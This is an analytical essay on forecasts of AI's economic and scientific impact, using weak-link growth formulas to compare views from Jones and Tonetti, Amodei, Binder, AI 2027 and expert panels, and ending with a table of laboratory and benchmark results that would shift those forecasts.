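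Definitions of transformative AI based on economic growth need care because a temporary burst of growth could meet them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) distinguishes a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate, from a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output. If AI doubled output over ten years and then had no further effect, it would add about 7% a year during that time. The same doubling over three years would add about 26% a year, which might pass a forecaster's threshold for explosive growth even though growth soon returned to normal.

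| Milestone | What it requires | Delay from slow physical work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Better than most professionals at non-physical tasks | Very little |
| Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Very little |
| A technology like electricity | Wide use across society | Some |
| Explosive growth with today's technology | Robots that build robots and factories | A lot if robots lag, little if only new science lags |
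| A century of medicine in a decade | New treatments that work in patients | A great deal |

The harms of AI may also depend less on laboratories than its benefits do. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain breaks if one link breaks, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great damage by hacking the financial system.

### A formula for weak links

Forecasts of growth and cures depend on weak links, steps that limit total output however much the other steps improve. Economists often represent them with a formula that can also describe research:

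Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is research output, X is the amount of thinking and L is the amount of laboratory work, with all three set to 1 today. The weight a measures how much thinking matters relative to laboratory work, and the exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, extra thinking can fully make up for missing experiments. If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling unless both grow.

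With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/L). Ten times as much thinking gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the output. With unlimited thinking, the 0.5/X term disappears and output only doubles. This is the same result Amdahl's law gives when half of the work speeds up. Other values of ρ give very different answers.

| ρ | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking | With unlimited thinking and 10 times the laboratory work |
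|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.33 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 40 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 160 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

(The formula divides by zero when ρ is exactly zero, but output approaches the square root of X times L as ρ approaches zero.) The first few rows barely differ when thinking grows tenfold but differ enormously when it grows a thousandfold, so today's modest gains in research productivity are weak evidence about which row is right.

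The last column shows why laboratory automation matters to these forecasts. Once thinking is abundant, output rises in proportion to laboratory work. If automation only doubled what laboratories can do, roughly the assumption in the review of biomedical research, the ceiling on output at ρ = −1 would rise from 2 to 4. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to thinking, and with a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, unlimited thinking alone would raise output tenfold.

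The value of ρ varies across science. In binder design, better ranking software let Claude find more binders with fewer laboratory tests, so thinking replaced some of the experiments. But thinking can't shorten a trial that measures a drug's effects over 52 weeks. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, uses one constant ρ for human and AI labour, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably much richer and will change over time. The ρ for drug development would rise if AI invented a laboratory test that predicts what happens in patients.

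### Why some forecasters expect decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's transformative effects will take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the assumptions behind their view, asks whether anyone can develop AGI in an "ivory tower", away from the messy situations where people would use it. For laboratory science, the evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Models became good at code and mathematics by practising on answers that a computer could check, and nobody has an equivalent check for thin films. The evidence for their view is much weaker in office work, where much of the feedback is already digital.

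One critic replies in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects would not make AI similar to earlier technologies. That is correct, but it does not settle the timing. A forecaster could agree that AI is unlike earlier technologies and still expect AI-designed medicines to spend years in trials. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also question the common-sense view that AI must speed up science because researchers will use it at every stage, from reading the literature to peer review.

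Economists reach similar dates by a different route. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them essential. They measure how easily tasks replace one another by σ = 1/(1 − ρ) and set it at 0.3, which corresponds to the top row of the table above. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

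(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so perfecting it would raise output by less than 1%. Workers receive about two-thirds of output. If half of that pays for cognitive work, then cognitive work accounts for about one-third of output, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by a little under 20%.

That figure is too low for a forecast, because the formula keeps the people and machines on the other tasks fixed. If all the cognitive workers moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, the same model would give almost 50%. The result also depends heavily on σ: at 0.75, infinitely productive cognitive work would more than triple output even if nobody changed jobs.

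Jones and Tonetti then let AI speed up the search for new ideas, so that automation leads to ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one scenario, machines keep improving on each task about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have across American business. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other scenario, every machine improves as fast as computers have, with a gap of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income means only that the model has stopped describing anything real.)

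In the slower scenario, whether the last 3% of tasks can ever be automated makes no visible difference for about 75 years. That forecast therefore depends more on how quickly machines take over the other 97% than on whether a robot could one day do everything a chemist does.

The historical part of their work is more directly relevant to laboratories. They estimate that American business productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did but had taken over no new ones. If research follows the same pattern, improving structure prediction further will add much less than automating a step that people still do, such as identifying the product of a failed synthesis.

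The weakest part of the evidence is the measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they describe the numbers as preliminary. The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, but actual growth has been about 2%. If all machines were already improving like computers, growth should be faster than it has been.

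Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees with Jones that very capable AI is compatible with modest growth for a decade or two. Others accept Jones's model but dispute its inputs. For example, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040 but expects at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. That seems right, although the groups also disagree about how soon AI will be able to do most jobs, and knowing σ would not settle that question.

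### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei accepts that physical limits exist but thinks intelligence can find ways around many of them. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He writes that cells grow at their own speed and that many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the last. Over time, though, an AI could invent faster experiments or build instruments that collect the missing data.

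His forecast is that powerful AI would give us 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. It rests on a claim about where progress comes from. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks more talent would increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He gives three reasons:

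- The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or long searches.
- Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects are often small and overlooked, so money and equipment were not what held them back.

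These reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Scientists who make one big discovery also get better laboratories and students, which may help them make more. In the 25 years between CRISPR's discovery and its use as a gene-editing tool, biologists ran the experiments that showed what the system does, so progress required more than thinking. Lists of overlooked projects also leave out the ones that failed.

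In the weak-link formula with a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, output cannot rise tenfold unless laboratory work grows at least fivefold, however much thinking is added. Amodei expects a great deal of parallel work because many discoveries do not depend on one another, and extra laboratories can supply it. He doubts that biology could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to wait for others. His forecast is therefore less extreme than it sounds, but it assumes a large expansion of laboratories as well as a much better AI.

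Clinical trials are the hardest part of Amodei's case. He argues that they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. This is statistically sound, since the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect size, and a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. He also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year. But a pandemic produces many infections within weeks. In a lung disease that worsens over years, a better drug does not show its benefit any sooner, so larger effects would shorten recruitment more than the wait for results.

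Results from current models cannot confirm or refute a forecast about an AI that does not exist yet. The closest case, Anthropic's enzyme system, fits both halves of Amodei's argument. Claude's agents found an unusual pattern in 21 hours, but biologists are still working out what it does.

Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one writer asks how anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck has no way around it. Nobody can, and Amodei himself allows for a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years. But nobody can be confident that a way around exists either. The AI-chosen targets for eczema and ALS failed in trials, and nobody could have been confident of that beforehand.

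### Could AI research speed up first?

AI research takes place mostly on computers, so it could accelerate while laboratories stay slow. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes such a future, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. Second Thoughts considers the scenario the most thorough published case for a fast transformation.

Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling its ability doubles the research it does each month, and that each doubling of ability takes d times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes d/2 times as long as the one before. If d is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes nine and the one after that just under seven. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, although some other limit would stop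 them first. If d is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

AI research has weak links too. To test an idea, researchers have to train a model, which takes chips, electricity and often weeks of computing. In the weak-link formula, L would stand for these computing experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, ρ = −1 and the weights are equal, unlimited thinking would only double the speed of AI research. Jones adds that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

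This ceiling is less firm in AI research than in a chemistry laboratory. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, so progress in thinking also increases L, whereas better software cannot make a chemist's furnace run faster. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model first. The best direct evidence is the estimate by METR's researchers that scores at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helped. That shows the loop has started, but not whether d is above or below 2.

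Strong feedback can also take a long time to have visible effects. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between ideas and automation in one number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in their slower scenario and 2.06 in their faster one. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years because people still have to do the tasks that machines cannot.

Faster AI research would increase the amount of thinking available to every other science at once. A forecaster can expect very rapid progress in AI and still expect new materials to arrive slowly. The two forecasts conflict only if ρ for materials research is close to zero or higher, or if better AI also builds more laboratories.

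### Robots that build factories

Some forecasters expect this. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the physical work, including making more machines. Binder used American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs certain amounts of electricity, ore and machinery. From these amounts, one can calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system can expand by reinvesting its own output.

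Binder estimates that physical output would double about every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. Binder does not convert these figures into economic growth, because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

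The calculation assumes that industries cannot replace one input with another at all, which is an even stricter weak-link assumption than Jones and Tonetti's. It still produces explosive growth because no input stays fixed. People are the one input that today's economy cannot manufacture. If robots can replace them, L grows as fast as X, and ρ hardly matters. The two models therefore differ mostly in whether they assume robots can replace people.

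Binder also assumes no new science. The economy he models copies the factories of 2017, so it does not need new materials, better catalysts or shorter drug trials. Slow progress on most physical-science tasks is therefore weaker evidence against an industrial explosion than against the medical forecasts, where copying what already exists does not help.

His argument depends instead on the claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. He points out that people have done skilled work through remotely operated machines since the 1940s, so the hardware is adequate and only the control is missing. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But researchers are still testing laboratory robots on pouring measured amounts of liquid, and a factory full of machines needs somebody to deal with new kinds of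 faults. Binder agrees that current systems are not close to AGI and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

If a few tasks could not be automated, he says, workers freed from everything else could do them. With one task in 20 left for people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Reassigning workers is practical for tasks that most people can learn, but less so for tasks that need years of training. It does not reduce waiting, since 20 times as many technicians would not make a battery complete its 1,000 test cycles any sooner.

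In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. They expect three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines build copies of themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They discuss growth with doubling times as short as a week, eventually limited by natural resources.

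The evidence on physical-science tasks bears on the first and last phases. In the trial with 153 beginners, a small test of AI directing people, the models of mid-2025 made no clear difference to how many finished. However, participants were free to ignore the models, and an employer would organise the work better. Atom-by-atom manufacturing would require more control over matter than any experiment described so far has shown. Heating powder in a furnace, for example, does not control where each atom goes. A weekly doubling very probably requires atom-by-atom manufacturing, though Binder's yearly doubling does not.

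### What expert panels expect from science

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagree a lot, which the median forecasts don't show. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

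In mathematics, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A year later, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of these problems, if the certified proof stands. Few people who gave a 60% chance can have expected this in 2026, but a single early success does not show that 60% was too low, since the forecast allowed for any year up to 2040.

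In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel forecast that rapid AI progress could prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate and add ten years to life expectancy. Amodei's essay suggests a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. Both forecasts assume very capable AI, so they differ mainly on how far biology and medicine can keep up with it.

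### Have forecasters been too cautious?

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on digital benchmarks. In late 2025, LEAP asked what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best model would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

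The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Still, the forecasts keep erring in the same direction. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected the best time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes appeared on METR's chart while the survey was still open.

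In a rare check on forecasts about AI, the chemists Glen Hocky and Andrew White graded predictions they had made in 2021 about language models in chemistry. At the time, a journal editor told them that the benefits for chemists were "not sufficiently clear". In *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years*, Hocky and White (2025) count six predictions as right, three as partly right and two as wrong. Both wrong predictions were too pessimistic about the models. They had expected cost to limit use and chemists to need special skill in wording their requests. They also failed to foresee reasoning models and agents that carry out long tasks. These errors don't necessarily justify moving every forecast about AI forward by a similar amount, including those about laboratories.

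So chemists who were unusually optimistic about AI in 2021 still underestimated it. But nearly all of their predictions concerned code, text and teaching, so this is another record of forecasts about digital tasks. Their later assessment of physical work is much more reserved. They describe progress in planning syntheses as recent and not yet widely adopted, and automated laboratories as a research topic with only a few examples. White has a financial interest in companies that automate scientific discovery, so he had little reason to understate their progress.

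Expectations about physical science have often been too high. In 2011 the American government wanted to halve the time it takes to develop new materials, and experiments are still delaying that. Hassabis expected trials of Isomorphic's drugs by the end of 2025. Amodei writes that mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did well but did not transform it as people had hoped. These are goals and hopes, which tend to be optimistic in any field, so comparing them with a panel's median forecast would be unfair.

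Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Scores for protein structure prediction improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and a forecast that extended this trend to 2020 would have missed the largest advance in the field's history. Forecasts in the physical sciences have erred in both directions, and there are very few examples. The sensible adjustment is to widen their ranges at both ends, whereas forecasts of digital benchmarks should also move earlier.

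Better evidence would be easy to collect. Panels like LEAP could predict the results of the next CASP, or what share of a published list of compounds a laboratory will manage to make. After a few rounds, it would be clear whether experts underestimate AI on laboratory tasks, as they do on computer tasks.

### Results that should change a forecast

The table lists results that could appear within a few years, so forecasters do not have to wait for growth statistics. The thresholds are matters of judgement, chosen to be large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain a result that meets them.

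| What to watch | Latest result | Would suggest faster change | Would suggest slower change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking how tightly drug-like molecules bind, in a blind test | 0.42, where 1 is perfect | Above 0.7 on unfamiliar proteins | About 0.4 again, despite large new collections of data |
| Making ordered compounds that databases list as stable or nearly so | 8 of 34 | 20 or more of 34, chosen by outsiders | About a quarter again, with better models |
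| Recipes for new thin films | 1 of more than 500 plausible on paper | Most of a random sample work in a laboratory | Graders approve the recipes but the films fail |
| Beginners with and without AI | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the central tasks | Several times as many succeed with AI | No difference in a larger trial with current models |
| AI-discovered drugs in Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | At least half of 100 drugs | About a third of 100 drugs |
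| One automated laboratory using another's records | No clear test yet | Far fewer experiments on a related material | Hardly any saving |
| Robots | Basic laboratory jobs still under test | Weeks of varied work without human help | Reliable only at fixed routines |
| AI research with a fixed supply of chips | Progress perhaps twice as fast, with chips not held fixed | Each doubling of ability comes sooner | Progress slows when computing stops growing |

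These results matter for different forecasts. Success with robots would support Binder's forecast of an industrial explosion, even if no new compound were made. Success in Phase 2 would support Amodei's medical forecast, particularly if the drugs acted on targets that AI had chosen. It would be almost no evidence about factories. The result in the table's last row matters most for forecasts of AGI as LEAP defines it.

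Comparing how plausible film recipes look with whether they work would help separate two explanations for slow progress. If the recipes come to look plausible and also work, the models mainly lacked knowledge that better training can supply. If they look plausible but still fail, the missing knowledge is probably not in anything the models were trained on or their graders have read, and someone will have to run experiments to get it.

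The first of these results could come from blind tests and synthesis attempts, which take months. Drug trials will take much longer, and even the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib cannot finish before the summer of 2027.
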